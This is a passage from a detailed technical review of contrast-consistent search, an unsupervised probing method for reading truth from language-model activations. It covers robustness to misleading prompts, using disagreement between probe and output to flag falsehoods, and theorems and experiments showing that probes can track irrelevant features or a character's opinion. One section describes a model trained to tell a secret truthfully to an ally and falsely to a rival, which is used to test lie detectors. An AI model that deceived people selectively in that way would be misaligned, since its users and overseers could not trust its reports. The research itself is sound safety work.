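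The result is still useful because CCS kept working when something disturbed UnifiedQA's output. But the original aim was to find out what happens when a model has the right answer and something pushes it to give the wrong one, which is different from a model being confused by an odd prompt.

### Encoder and decoder activations

The robustness of CCS on UnifiedQA also depends on which part of the network the activations come from. The table's figures use activations from the encoder, which reads the input, rather than the decoder, which writes the output. When Burns and colleagues applied CCS to decoder activations, adding the misleading prefix lowered its accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%. That 7.5-point drop is close to the 9.5-point drop in the accuracy of the model's output.

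For encoder activations, the encoder receives the question and a proposed answer, and the decoder is not used. For decoder activations, the encoder receives only the question, and the decoder receives the proposed answer. The decoder version probes the part of the network that produces the output, so it is not very surprising that the probe and the output lose accuracy together. Burns and colleagues conclude that earlier layers are more robust and less closely tied to the output.

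Halawi and colleagues found a comparable division in models that have no separate encoder. The split between early and late layers described earlier for GPT-J appeared in all eleven of their models, and within each model it came at about the same depth on almost every dataset. On all fourteen datasets, stopping Llama-2-7B after layer 19 gave better answers than running the whole network. The benefit varied by model. When labels were swapped, removing the late layers helped GPT-J by ten points but the larger GPT-NeoX by less than one.

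Someone using CCS on questions without known answers would have to choose the right activations in advance. Burns and colleagues chose the part of the network with the lower training loss. This rule needs no labels, and for UnifiedQA it picked the robust part, but it is unclear whether it would always do so. A left-to-right model offers only a choice of layers, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* found that the accuracy of CCS varied considerably between layers even on ordinary benchmarks.

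### Four stronger prompts

*Robustness of Contrast-Consistent Search to Adversarial Prompting*, a November 2023 post by Nandi Schoots, Ian Fan and colleagues, reports a more demanding test. They describe the 2022 prefix as having had limited success and try four alternatives. Schoots supervised the project as part of AI Safety Hub Labs, a twelve-week programme that paired early-career researchers with a more senior supervisor.

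| Added text | Position | Models whose output it affected |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the incorrect answer?" | After the question | UnifiedQA, RoBERTa, DeBERTa |
| "What is the incorrect answer?" | Before the question | UnifiedQA, T5 |
| "One of the following choices is" and the wrong answer | Before the question | All four |
| "One of the following choices is" and the right answer | Before the question | All four |

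The table leaves out GPT-J, which Schoots and colleagues excluded from their analysis because its output was right only 52.4% of the time on unaltered questions and barely changed under any of the prompts. They left out T0 from the start because of its training data. On each of the remaining four models, at least one prompt lowered the output's accuracy by more than 25 points, to below 50%, which is worse than guessing on questions with two options. The 2022 prefix never lowered accuracy below 50%.

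Schoots and colleagues trained CCS on ordinary questions and then tested it on altered ones. This is closer to how the method might be used, since a user can train a probe on normal prompts but can't foresee everything that might later distort the output. They did the same with a supervised probe and tested 100 random directions as a baseline. They always scored answers against the original question, even when the prompt asked for the incorrect answer.

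Prompts that lowered the accuracy of the model's output generally also lowered that of both trained probes, though less severely, and the supervised probe was less affected than CCS. UnifiedQA gave the best results. The three prompts that could mislead it reduced its output accuracy to 55% or less, while CCS accuracy stayed at 67% or above. When the prompt asked for the incorrect answer before giving the question, output accuracy fell from 85% to 27%, while CCS accuracy fell only from 81% to 80%.

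UnifiedQA mostly gave the incorrect answer because the prompt asked for it, so the 27% accuracy does not show that the model was fooled. Its replies were correct as responses to the added question. To give the wrong answer 73% of the time, the model must be able to tell which answer is right. CCS needs the model to evaluate the truth of its input, and this task requires something very similar. The result is still impressive, because the probe continued to track the answer to the original question while the output tracked its opposite. But this is a favourable case for CCS, and any probe would have more difficulty recovering the right answer from a model that had stopped working it out.

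With DeBERTa, accuracy fell below 31% for every method, including the supervised probe, when the prompt named the wrong answer first. Schoots and colleagues must have kept the labelling that suited the ordinary questions, because CCS could not score below 50% if they had picked the better labelling on each test set, as the 2022 paper did. With the labelling kept fixed, the probes would have been right about half the time if the added sentence had simply erased the answer from the activations, but they did much worse than that.

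The added sentence was true. It mentioned the wrong answer as one of the choices, without recommending it or attributing it to anybody. This was enough to make a probe trained with correct labels prefer the wrong answer, so the failure can't come from the CCS loss alone. Either the direction that separated right from wrong answers on ordinary questions also responds to whether the prompt has mentioned an answer, or the mention changed DeBERTa's assessment of the two options. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because this prompt always named the wrong answer.

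### Using disagreement to detect falsehood

If CCS stays accurate when the model's output does not, disagreement between the two might indicate that the output is false. Schoots and colleagues measured how often they disagreed on UnifiedQA and how often CCS was right when they did. On ordinary questions, they disagreed 24% of the time, and CCS was right in 51% of those cases. When the request for the incorrect answer came first, they disagreed 70% of the time, and CCS was right in 86% of those cases. No other model showed such a strong effect.

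One can check these figures against the accuracies. Each question has two possible answers, so whenever CCS and the output disagree, exactly one of them is right. Suppose they disagree on a fraction $d$ of the questions and CCS is right in a fraction $r$ of those. Then

$$\text{accuracy of CCS} - \text{accuracy of output} = dr - d(1-r) = d(2r-1)$$

For the altered questions, this gives 0.70 × 0.72, or about 50 points, and the reported difference is 53 (80% against 27%). For the ordinary questions, it puts CCS about half a point ahead, but the reported accuracies put it four points behind (81% against 85%). The mismatch probably arises because Schoots and colleagues calculated every figure separately for each dataset and then averaged, so a dataset with very few disagreements counts as much toward the 51% as one with many.

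The accuracies and disagreement rates are simple averages, so they can be combined without this problem. Out of 100 questions, they imply the following:

| | Ordinary questions | Request for the incorrect answer first |
|---|---|---|
| CCS right, output wrong | 10 | 61.5 |
| Output right, CCS wrong | 14 | 8.5 |
| Both right | 71 | 18.5 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 11.5 |

By this calculation, CCS is right in 42% of disagreements on ordinary questions and 88% of those on altered questions. The main finding still holds, and the difference between the two settings is slightly larger than reported.

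Most of that contrast comes from the difference in how often outputs are wrong overall. With the altered prompt, 73% of all outputs are wrong, so flagging outputs at random would be right 73% of the time. Among the outputs CCS disagrees with, 88% are wrong. On ordinary questions, 15% of all outputs are wrong, compared with 42% of those CCS disagrees with. Schoots and colleagues describe their 51% as no better than guessing, which is true if the aim is to decide whether to trust CCS or the output. But disagreement is still a useful sign that an output may be false, even on ordinary questions.

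The detector also makes many mistakes. It flags 84% of the wrong outputs in the altered setting, but also 31% of the correct ones. On ordinary questions, it flags 67% of the wrong outputs and 16% of the correct ones. The overall rate of disagreement between the probe and the output could be more useful. It nearly tripled when the prompt changed, and a user could notice such a jump without knowing the correct answers. The jump would suggest that something about the prompt had altered the output, but not whether the probe had been affected as well. On DeBERTa, the sentence naming the wrong answer pushed the probe and the output in the same direction, and the disagreement rate does not detect mistakes that both make.

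### Which models the tests cover

The evidence that CCS is robust comes from UnifiedQA and, to a lesser extent, T5, the model on which UnifiedQA is based. Schoots and colleagues found CCS most stable on these two models and suggest that T5 may represent truth along a more prominent direction than the others do. If so, the stability would reflect this one family of models rather than CCS itself. Neither set of prompts misled GPT-J, the only left-to-right model in either test, so its results don't show how CCS behaves when such a model produces false answers.

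Two studies from 2026 suggest what to expect from newer left-to-right models, although neither uses CCS. *The Truth Was Never Gone* also trains probes on ordinary cases and tests them on altered ones. Its main experiment uses a Gemma-2-9B model trained with reinforcement learning to report a secret value from its prompt, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Supervised probes trained only on conversations with the ally scored 0.006 at the last layer on conversations with the rival, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their predictions were almost exactly reversed, much like those of the probes on DeBERTa. At earlier layers, probes trained in the same way could recover the true value perfectly.

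The same paper shows that accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor predictor of accuracy on altered ones. Two probes for Llama-3.1-8B were both perfect on conversations with the ally, but on the same set of conversations with the rival, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080. The probes differed only in the wording of the instructions in their training prompts, and the one that failed had been trained on the wording used in the test. Since the prompt states the secret value, a successful probe may be reading a copy of the prompt rather than information the model already contained.

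*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tests facts that the model has to supply itself. It put each of 25 facts to Minerva-7B in five misleading ways, for 125 prompts in total, and the model answered 29 of them wrongly. In 25 of those 29 cases, the correct word was still readable in the network's later-middle layers. Most of the errors came from prompts that presupposed something false, so the result may not extend to other kinds of misleading prompt. "Readable" is also a fairly weak condition, because the count was stable when the correct word could be any of the five highest-ranked candidates but fell sharply when it had to rank first. Someone who didn't already know the answer would still need a way to choose among the five.

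The prompts in both tests of CCS asked for a wrong answer, mentioned one, or surrounded the question with nonsense, but none said that somebody believed the wrong answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* added a stated belief to prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, in the form of a character who agrees with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and CCS became less accurate.

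## Why the training objective does not single out truth

Burns and colleagues based the loss function of contrast-consistent search (CCS) on the fact that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. They expected few other features inside a language model to behave this way, so a probe with a low loss would be tracking either truth or one of a few alternatives, which could be checked one by one. Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems showing that the loss is far less selective. For every way of sorting the questions into two groups, some probe sorts them that way and has the lowest possible loss, so when CCS does find truth, something besides the loss must be responsible.

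### Any yes-or-no property will do

Take any property that a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning an animal. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The property needn't have anything to do with the correct answer. Now define a probe by

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

If the question mentions an animal, this probe gives a probability of 1 to the "yes" text and 0 to the "no" text. For every other question, it does the reverse. The first theorem is that this probe has the lowest possible loss and that its final answers are simply $h(q)$. To prove it, one substitutes these outputs into the two parts of the loss:

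$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))\right]^2 = \left[h(q) - h(q)\right]^2 = 0$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h(q),\, 1 - h(q)\}^2 = 0$$

The second line holds because either $h(q)$ or $1 - h(q)$ is always 0. Both parts are squares, so neither can be lower than zero. The averaged score is

$$\tilde{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(h(q) + 1 - (1 - h(q))\right) = h(q)$$

The probe therefore assigns "yes" to exactly the questions that mention an animal, and its loss is zero. A probe that answered every question correctly could not have a lower loss. Ten questions allow 1,024 assignments of "yes" and "no", and for each assignment there is a probe with zero loss. Solving the sign problem discussed earlier, by learning which group means "yes", only halves the number of candidates.

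### Relabelling an imperfect probe

A real CCS probe never has a loss of exactly zero, because its sigmoid output never quite reaches 0 or 1. The second theorem shows that truth has no advantage among these probes either. Given any probe, whatever its loss, and any set of answers, one can construct another probe that has the same loss and gives those answers.

The construction uses the exclusive-or, written $\oplus$. The exclusive-or of two yes-or-no properties holds when exactly one of them does. Farquhar and colleagues extend it to probabilities:

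$$a \oplus b = (1 - a)\,b + (1 - b)\,a$$

If $b$ is 0, this equals $a$, and if $b$ is 1, it equals $1 - a$. Let $f(q)$ be the original probe's answer to a question, as 1 or 0, and let $g(q)$ be the answer wanted in its place. Then $f(q) \oplus g(q)$ is 1 exactly where the two differ, and the new probe is

$$p'(x) = p(x) \oplus \left[f(q) \oplus g(q)\right]$$

In words, the new probe keeps both outputs for a question if the original answer was already the wanted one. Otherwise it replaces each output with one minus that output. It remains to check that this replacement leaves the loss alone and reverses the answer. The consistency loss becomes

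$$\left[(1 - p(x^+)) - (1 - (1 - p(x^-)))\right]^2 = \left[1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\right]^2$$

The original was $[p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1]^2$, which is the same because squaring removes the sign.

The confidence loss requires a small correction. The 2022 version counts only outputs near 0 as confident and ignores those near 1, which biases probes toward low outputs for no good reason. Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version:

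$$L_{\text{confidence}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-),\, 1 - p(x^+),\, 1 - p(x^-)\}^2$$

The replacement swaps the first two numbers in this list with the last two, so the smallest of the four stays the same. The score changes from $\tilde{p}$ to $1 - \tilde{p}$, which reverses the answer.

The theorem doesn't really depend on the correction. The new probe could swap the two outputs instead of subtracting each from one, so that $x^+$ gets the old output for $x^-$ and vice versa. The swap doesn't change the 2022 loss, which is symmetric in the two outputs, and the score again becomes $1 - \tilde{p}$.

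Four example questions illustrate the relabelling. The original probe answers all of them correctly, while the new one answers according to whether the question mentions an animal. Each pair of outputs lists $p(x^+)$ first, and the losses use the symmetric version.

| Question | Correct answer | Mentions an animal | Original outputs | Score | Loss | New outputs | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
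| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Yes | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | No | No | 0.1, 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.1, 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Is 7 a prime number? | Yes | No | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Do spiders have six legs? | No | Yes | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The average loss is 0.035 for both probes. The original probe gets all four questions right and the new one gets two, which is no better than chance.

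### What a linear probe can express

The theorems prove that these probes exist but, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, not that training would find them, or even that a CCS probe could represent them. The proofs allow a probe to be any function of the text, whereas a CCS probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, followed by a sigmoid.

This restriction may exclude very little on the training questions. An activation in GPT-J has 4,096 numbers, while 600 questions in a single wording produce only 1,200 texts. With more numbers per activation than texts, a linear probe can usually sort the training questions in almost any way, even at random, and bring the loss as close to zero as one likes. Such a probe would have memorised the questions and would be useless on new ones. CCS doesn't overfit that completely, but Roger concludes from its high loss on test questions that it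 often overfits severely. Removing weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made the test loss much worse and lowered accuracy somewhat. Roger recommends more data or a stronger penalty.

The probe in the first theorem has to output 1 for texts that mention an animal and end in "yes", and for texts that don't mention an animal and end in "no". This is the exclusive-or of mentioning an animal and ending in "no". A linear probe can sort new questions this way only if a direction in the activations carries that information. A direction for "mentions an animal" would not be enough, because both texts in a contrast pair contain the same question. The probe would give them the same output, and confident outputs of 1 and 1 have a high consistency loss.

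Truth has the same structure. A text in a contrast pair is true if its final "yes" or "no" matches the correct answer. Combining the two is obviously useful to a model, since it amounts to checking an answer. It is much less obvious why a model would compute whether a text either mentions an animal or ends in "no", but not both. If models represented only useful combinations, the theorems would matter much less in practice.

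### Whether models represent exclusive-ors

This issue came up in an online discussion of an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which CCS often learned to detect an irrelevant word added to the prompt. Marks, who also studies how language models represent truth, objected that a probe for the added word would give both texts in a pair the same output and so have a high loss. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper, replied that the probe had learned the exclusive-or of the added word and the answer word. Normalisation doesn't remove this combination. Among the "yes" texts, the combination has one value when the added word is present and another when it is absent, and subtracting the average doesn't change that difference. Shah added that further normalisation would be hard to design because it would also have to preserve the combination that represents truth.

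A linear probe can learn an exclusive-or only if the model represents it along a separate direction. Suppose a model has one direction for property $a$ and another for property $b$. The four possible combinations then form the corners of a square, and the exclusive-or groups opposite corners together. No straight line separates the two pairs, so a line can classify at most three corners correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. Shah claimed that models do have a third direction for the exclusive-or, at least in the setting of the experiment and probably in others.

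Marks thought this very unlikely and set out to disprove it. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describes the test, which used statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela". Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained "not". A model has no apparent reason to track whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appears, yet a linear probe at layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B could detect this almost perfectly. The same was true of the other exclusive-ors Marks tried, and Marks conceded the point. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but their accuracy on the exclusive-or was at most 75%. The extra direction therefore comes from something the model learned and isn't just a by-product of its many dimensions.

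Two replies to the post report weaker results. One researcher tested an internal model on Amazon reviews labelled with "Alice" or "Bob". Probes detected both the name and the sentiment with over 90% accuracy, but detected their exclusive-or with at most 75% accuracy. Another researcher found that exclusive-or probes on Pythia-70m, a very small model, exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer and only at one point in training.

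Schouten and Bloem found a related pattern in Llama-2-7b, though they were not looking for arbitrary combinations. In their data, which consisted of statements about cities with and without a negation, three perpendicular directions separated the statements by whether they were true, whether the claim would be true without the negation, and whether they contained a negation. Each property is the exclusive-or of the other two, but all three are useful for the model to represent.

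Nobody in the discussion had a settled explanation for the arbitrary cases. Models might compute many combinations early on because some could be useful later. Or each feature might take a slightly different form when another is present, which would be enough for a probe to detect the combination. Marks leaned toward a third explanation, that a probe adds up weak signals from many features, each slightly correlated with the combination.

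Marks also found that a truth probe trained only on "Alice" statements transferred well to "Bob" statements. Marks noted that probes would rarely transfer to new material if exclusive-ors were as prominent as the properties that compose them. This probe would have picked up both truth and the exclusive-or of truth and "Alice", which give opposite answers on "Bob" statements, so its accuracy there would have fallen to about 50%. It probably transferred well because exclusive-ors vary less. Among the directions of greatest variance, "not" appeared along the first and the name along the third, while their exclusive-or began to appear only at the sixth.

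A linear probe can therefore express at least some of the irrelevant properties in the theorems. The property CCS finds depends on how prominent each property's direction is compared with the direction for truth, which varies with the model and the prompt.

### The pairs and the pull toward variance

Truth is prominent mainly because of how the data is designed. A contrast pair holds everything constant except the answer, and normalisation removes the answer word. This would explain why the PCA probe, which uses no consistency loss, does nearly as well as CCS. Scott Emmons, who made this point in the analysis described earlier, suggests that the small remaining gap may also have nothing to do with consistency, because CCS, unlike the PCA probe, can adjust the threshold between "yes" and "no".

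In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, Farquhar and colleagues found that PCA matched or beat CCS on ordinary prompts and varied less between random starts. So did k-means, a standard method for sorting points into clusters. They also measured how often CCS and PCA give the same answer. If two methods with accuracies $a$ and $b$ made their mistakes independently, they would agree on a fraction

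$$ab + (1 - a)(1 - b)$$

of the questions. For accuracies of 71% and 70%, that is 58%. In every case they tested, CCS and PCA agreed more often than this formula predicts. This is a fairly low bar, since any two reasonable methods would tend to make mistakes on the same hard questions. But together with the similar accuracies, it suggests that both usually find the same feature.

The loss also favors probes that pick up prominent features. In the experiment described earlier, Schouten and Bloem trained probes with only one part of the loss, and the other four datasets showed the same pattern as Amazon reviews. On those four, full CCS reached at least 87% accuracy. Probes trained with the confidence loss alone stayed within six points of full CCS, while those trained with the consistency loss alone reached only 60% to 70%.

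They then used film reviews to check where the learned directions pointed. Probes trained only for consistency had almost no component along the directions in which the activations vary most. Adding the confidence loss increased that component. Probes trained only for confidence had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the direction of greatest variance, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0.

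Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, provide separate evidence that the probabilities in CCS are not essential. Their alternative loss uses the midpoint between the two activations in a pair and the displacement from one to the other. With one balance between these quantities, it produced probes with weights very similar to those of CCS. Fry and colleagues tentatively report higher accuracy than CCS with a better balance. Farquhar and colleagues report that the outputs of these probes clustered around 0.5. Such outputs would score poorly under the CCS loss, so it is hard to interpret them as the model's degrees of belief.

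### Measuring consistency relative to variance

Consistency can still be useful. In the earlier comparison on activations taken at the full stop, it helped CCS avoid a high-variance direction that misled PCA.

Schouten and Bloem argue that the aim should be relative consistency. Outputs are automatically consistent along a direction in which the activations hardly vary, so consistency is informative only if the activations vary a lot along the direction and the two members of each pair still land on opposite sides of zero. CCS encourages this indirectly, by adding a confidence term that favours variance in general.

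They propose a more direct method. For a direction $n$ of length one, let $a_i = n^\top \tilde{\phi}(x_i^+)$ and $b_i = n^\top \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-)$ be the positions of the two texts in pair $i$. If the texts are on opposite sides of zero, $a_i + b_i$ is small compared with $a_i$ and $b_i$ themselves. One version of the method therefore looks for the direction in which the sums have the least variation relative to the positions:

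$$\sum_i (a_i + b_i)^2 - \sum_i (a_i^2 + b_i^2) = 2\sum_i a_i b_i$$

The right-hand side is strongly negative when the two texts in each pair lie far from zero on opposite sides. The variance that PCA maximises, written out earlier, contains the same product plus two terms that increase with variance of any kind. The new method keeps only the product, which measures opposition. A second version divides the two sums on the left instead of subtracting them.

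Finding the best direction is then an eigenvalue problem, which can be solved exactly with standard linear algebra, without gradient descent or a random starting point. The calculation also returns a ranked list of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the two texts in a pair oppose each other along it.

When CCS reached the same accuracy from every starting point, the eigenvalue method almost exactly matched it. In other cases, its accuracy usually fell between the best and worst runs of CCS. At the full stop, the subtraction version reached 99% on the city statements and 93% on Amazon reviews, where PCA had done little better than chance. This version therefore keeps the advantage of CCS over PCA without depending on a good starting point.

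The theorems apply to this method too, because many properties besides truth can flip between the two texts in a pair. The COPA dataset provides a naturally occurring example. Each item describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects. One text in the contrast pair has the first option as its answer, and the other has the second. CCS accuracy on COPA ranged from 51% to 68% depending on the random start, with a median of 55%. The eigenvalue method's top direction reached 53%.

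To find out what the top direction represented, Schouten and Bloem looked at the items with the most extreme values. In one, a man cuts in front of the narrator in a long line. "I confronted him" scored 2.3 and "I smiled at him" scored −2.9. In another, a host serves dinner, and the guests either go hungry (3.2) or are gracious (−2.3). The direction represented which option was more unpleasant. When one option is pleasant and the other isn't, exactly one text in the pair endorses the unpleasant option, so sentiment satisfies the consistency condition just as truth does. The second-ranked direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best run of CCS.

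On Amazon reviews, the first eigenvalue was clearly larger than the rest, which suggests that only one property flips between the texts. On COPA, the first two stood out. The eigenvalues were more evenly spread on the datasets where CCS was unreliable. Someone without labels could use such a pattern to detect that the pairs differ in several ways. But deciding which direction corresponded to truth still took human judgement about the items, and a single large eigenvalue would not show that its direction did.

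### How many directions pass

Burns hoped that CCS would be useful even if it did not find truth directly. If a model has only a few features that behave like truth, a little extra information would be enough to choose among them. Roger tested how many accurate probes there are by running CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. For UnifiedQA, with one probe trained on all the datasets, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%.

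Roger concludes that choosing the right direction could take at least 20 bits of information, because combinations of the 20 directions are often good candidates too. Random probes also averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. If so many directions are accurate, finding one is weak evidence of having found the model's beliefs.

One of the 2022 paper's authors accepted the measurements but disputed what they imply. Going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate by a factor of five, so CCS still does much better than a random probe. Also, 20 accurate directions need not represent 20 different properties. If every true text has an activation near (1, 1, 1) and every false one near (−1, −1, −1), then each of the three coordinates alone separates true from false. The coordinate directions are perpendicular, but they all classify the texts the same way.

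Another of Roger's experiments supports this reply. Roger used labels to compute the direction from the average false text to the average true text, then removed that direction from the activations. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%, so all the information a linear probe could use was accessible through that one direction, although CCS had not found it. Roger also found that CCS runs from different random starts produced fairly similar directions, at least on datasets where accuracy was high.

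The reply is convincing about the geometry, so we can't infer how many truth-like features a model has from the number of accurate directions. We would need to check whether the probes disagree on questions where the truth differs from, say, popular belief. Roger tested them on questions that a supervised probe could answer with at least 90% accuracy, using labels people had supplied. On such questions, a probe for truth and a probe for what people think would give almost the same answers.

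### Other properties with the same consistency

A richer test of consistency could rule out some of the irrelevant properties in the theorems. A probe that detects animals would output "yes" for both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?", so it would fail a test for whether it labels incompatible claims as true. Researchers could add tests for "and", "or" and implication, and each would eliminate more candidates.

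*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) argues that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found truth. A probe might instead track whether a statement agrees with a careful encyclopedia. For any question the encyclopedia covers, one answer would agree with it and the other would contradict it, and its claims might obey the rest of logic as well. The same holds for any person with a complete and coherent set of opinions. Where the encyclopedia is wrong, the probe would be wrong too, without breaking any rule of consistency. This argument is more general than the theorems, which concern only the CCS loss.

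Levinstein and Herrmann also report that CCS failed to learn truth in several experimental settings. According to Farquhar and colleagues' summary of these results, CCS sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth. Schouten and Bloem suggest that it may have learned some other feature that differed between the texts, as on COPA. These failures show that the freedom the theorems describe matters in practice.

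Although its training objective does not single out truth, CCS often worked. It reached high accuracy on many datasets, and probes trained on one task transferred to others. An arbitrary sorting of the questions would not achieve either result. Supervised training also leaves the result open, since correct labels for 600 questions don't logically determine the answer to the next one, yet supervised probes still generalise. In both cases, researchers rely on inductive bias, the tendency of a training procedure to find some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

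Supervised probes differ from CCS in two ways. Labels rule out every sorting that gets the training questions wrong, including sorting by whether they mention an animal, whereas the CCS loss rules out none. Researchers can also check a supervised probe on more labelled questions, but CCS is meant for questions that have no labels. The past accuracy of CCS is good evidence that truth, or something that agrees with it, was the most prominent property that flipped within the pairs in the datasets tested. Trusting CCS on new questions requires a reason to think this is still the case.

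On some natural datasets, unsupervised methods can find a feature other than truth. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared CCS, PCA and other methods on political claims from the LIAR dataset. A method could sort these claims by truth or by political leaning, and the prompt specified which to use. Most methods found the political leaning even when the prompt asked about truth.

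## Probes that report a character's opinion instead of the correct answer

The theorems don't establish what contrast-consistent search (CCS) finds in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues tested it on prompts where something other than truth was likely to be prominent. In four tests, they added a random word, a character's stated opinion, a description of how a character answers, or an instruction to answer carefully. The results were strong for the random word and the stated opinion. In the main experiments, the unsupervised probes stopped recovering the correct answer, and most of them tracked the added word or opinion instead. The result for the described character was mixed, because the effect has appeared in only one of six models. The instruction changed the probes' accuracy, but this is weaker evidence that they report anyone's opinion.

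### How the tests worked

| Test | What the prompt adds | Main dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | "Banana" or "Shed" after the answer | IMDb film reviews |
| Stated opinion | "Alice thinks it is positive" (or "negative") before the answer | IMDb film reviews |
| Implied opinion | Examples in which Alice refuses to answer "Company" | DBpedia, where the task is to name a text's topic |
| Careful instruction | Advice to avoid common myths, with or without a "Professor Smith" | TruthfulQA |

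Farquhar and colleagues used three language models: T5-11B, which also appears in the 2022 paper by Burns and colleagues; T5-FLAN-XXL, which is the same model after further training to follow instructions; and Chinchilla-70B, a larger left-to-right model. They took activations from the encoder's output in the two T5 models and from layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla.

In each test, they compared CCS with the PCA probe, k-means clustering, a supervised probe and a probe with random weights. They ran every method with 50 random seeds and reported all the runs, whereas Burns and colleagues had reported only the run with the lowest loss. They also trained CCS without weight decay, although Roger had found that weight decay reduces overfitting. Both choices probably make CCS look less reliable than it did in 2022. But the PCA probe and k-means don't use the CCS loss, so the details of CCS training can't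 fully explain failures that all three methods share.

Farquhar and colleagues report that the supervised probe worked well in all the experiments. However, they measured its accuracy on its own training questions, which a linear probe can memorise. A later group provided better evidence by repeating the tests on other models and keeping 30% of the questions for testing.

### A random word after the answer

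The ordinary prompt contains a film review and ends with "Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is positive", or the same sentence with "negative". Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" after this sentence for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Both texts in a contrast pair had the same added word, which was unrelated to the review.

On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods classified the reviews well with the ordinary prompt. With the random words, their accuracy fell to about 50%, or chance. The PCA probe and k-means sorted the reviews by whether the prompt ended in "Banana" or "Shed". CCS did so perfectly in many of its 50 runs. The other runs matched the random word less well but didn't recover the sentiment either.

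A CCS probe can separate reviews by their random word, with a low loss, by detecting the exclusive-or of the random word and the answer word. Suppose it outputs 1 for texts ending in "positive. Banana" or "negative. Shed", and 0 for the other two endings. The two outputs in each pair then add up to 1, and the averaged score is 1 for every "Banana" review and 0 for every "Shed" review.

Another experiment in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* supports the claim that such combinations survive normalisation. Marks grouped the statements by whether they contained the word "not" and subtracted each group's average activation from the activations in that group. A linear probe could then no longer detect "not", but a probe could still detect whether a statement contained exactly one of "not" and the name "Alice".

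The test is harsh in that it makes the random word about as prominent as it could be. The word comes after the answer, so it is the last token, and CCS uses the activation at that token. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a real dataset is unlikely to contain such a drastic feature.

The effect also varied between datasets and models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Chinchilla gave roughly the same pattern, although the unsupervised methods had not been very accurate there to begin with. On DBpedia, the correct answer was more prominent than the random word, and the PCA probe and k-means mostly found it, while CCS sometimes found one and sometimes the other. T5-11B gave results much like Chinchilla's on the reviews and BoolQ. On DBpedia, all the unsupervised methods were near chance with T5-11B, even though the supervised probe could solve the task. The random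 words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less, but some CCS runs still learned them.

In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on film reviews with six smaller models. On one, Mistral-7B, CCS averaged 53% accuracy and the PCA probe 51%, while a supervised probe reached 94%. A linear probe could therefore still read the sentiment from the activations, but the unsupervised methods had found a different direction.

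### Alice's stated opinion

A character's opinion is a more realistic distraction than a random word. In the second test, the prompt introduces Alice as an expert at classifying film reviews and adds, "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." It then gives the review, followed by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". Finally, it asks "What do you think?" and ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". Farquhar and colleagues assigned Alice's opinions at random, so she is right about half the time.

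CCS, the PCA probe and k-means on Chinchilla all predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the sentiment of the review. With the random words, CCS had given two distinct kinds of result depending on its random start, but it did not do so here. In a plot of the activations, the points formed two main groups, one for each opinion, and within each group they separated less clearly by sentiment. The model had represented both properties, but the methods all found the opinion because it accounted for more of the variation.

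The pattern was similar on BoolQ and DBpedia, and on T5-11B. A single mention of Alice's view had too little effect on the instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, so Farquhar and colleagues used a more emphatic prompt in which Alice repeats her opinion in different words, for instance by insisting that the review is clearly positive. The unsupervised probes then mostly found Alice's view in this model too, although CCS still found the correct answer in some runs.

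Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of times Alice's opinion was stated from zero to seven to see how much emphasis was necessary. One statement was enough for the probes to track her opinion in Chinchilla and T5-11B, while T5-FLAN-XXL needed several. They suspect that instruction tuning made T5-FLAN-XXL more robust. The comparison with T5-11B supports this, since T5-FLAN-XXL was tuned from T5-11B, but it is only one pair of models.

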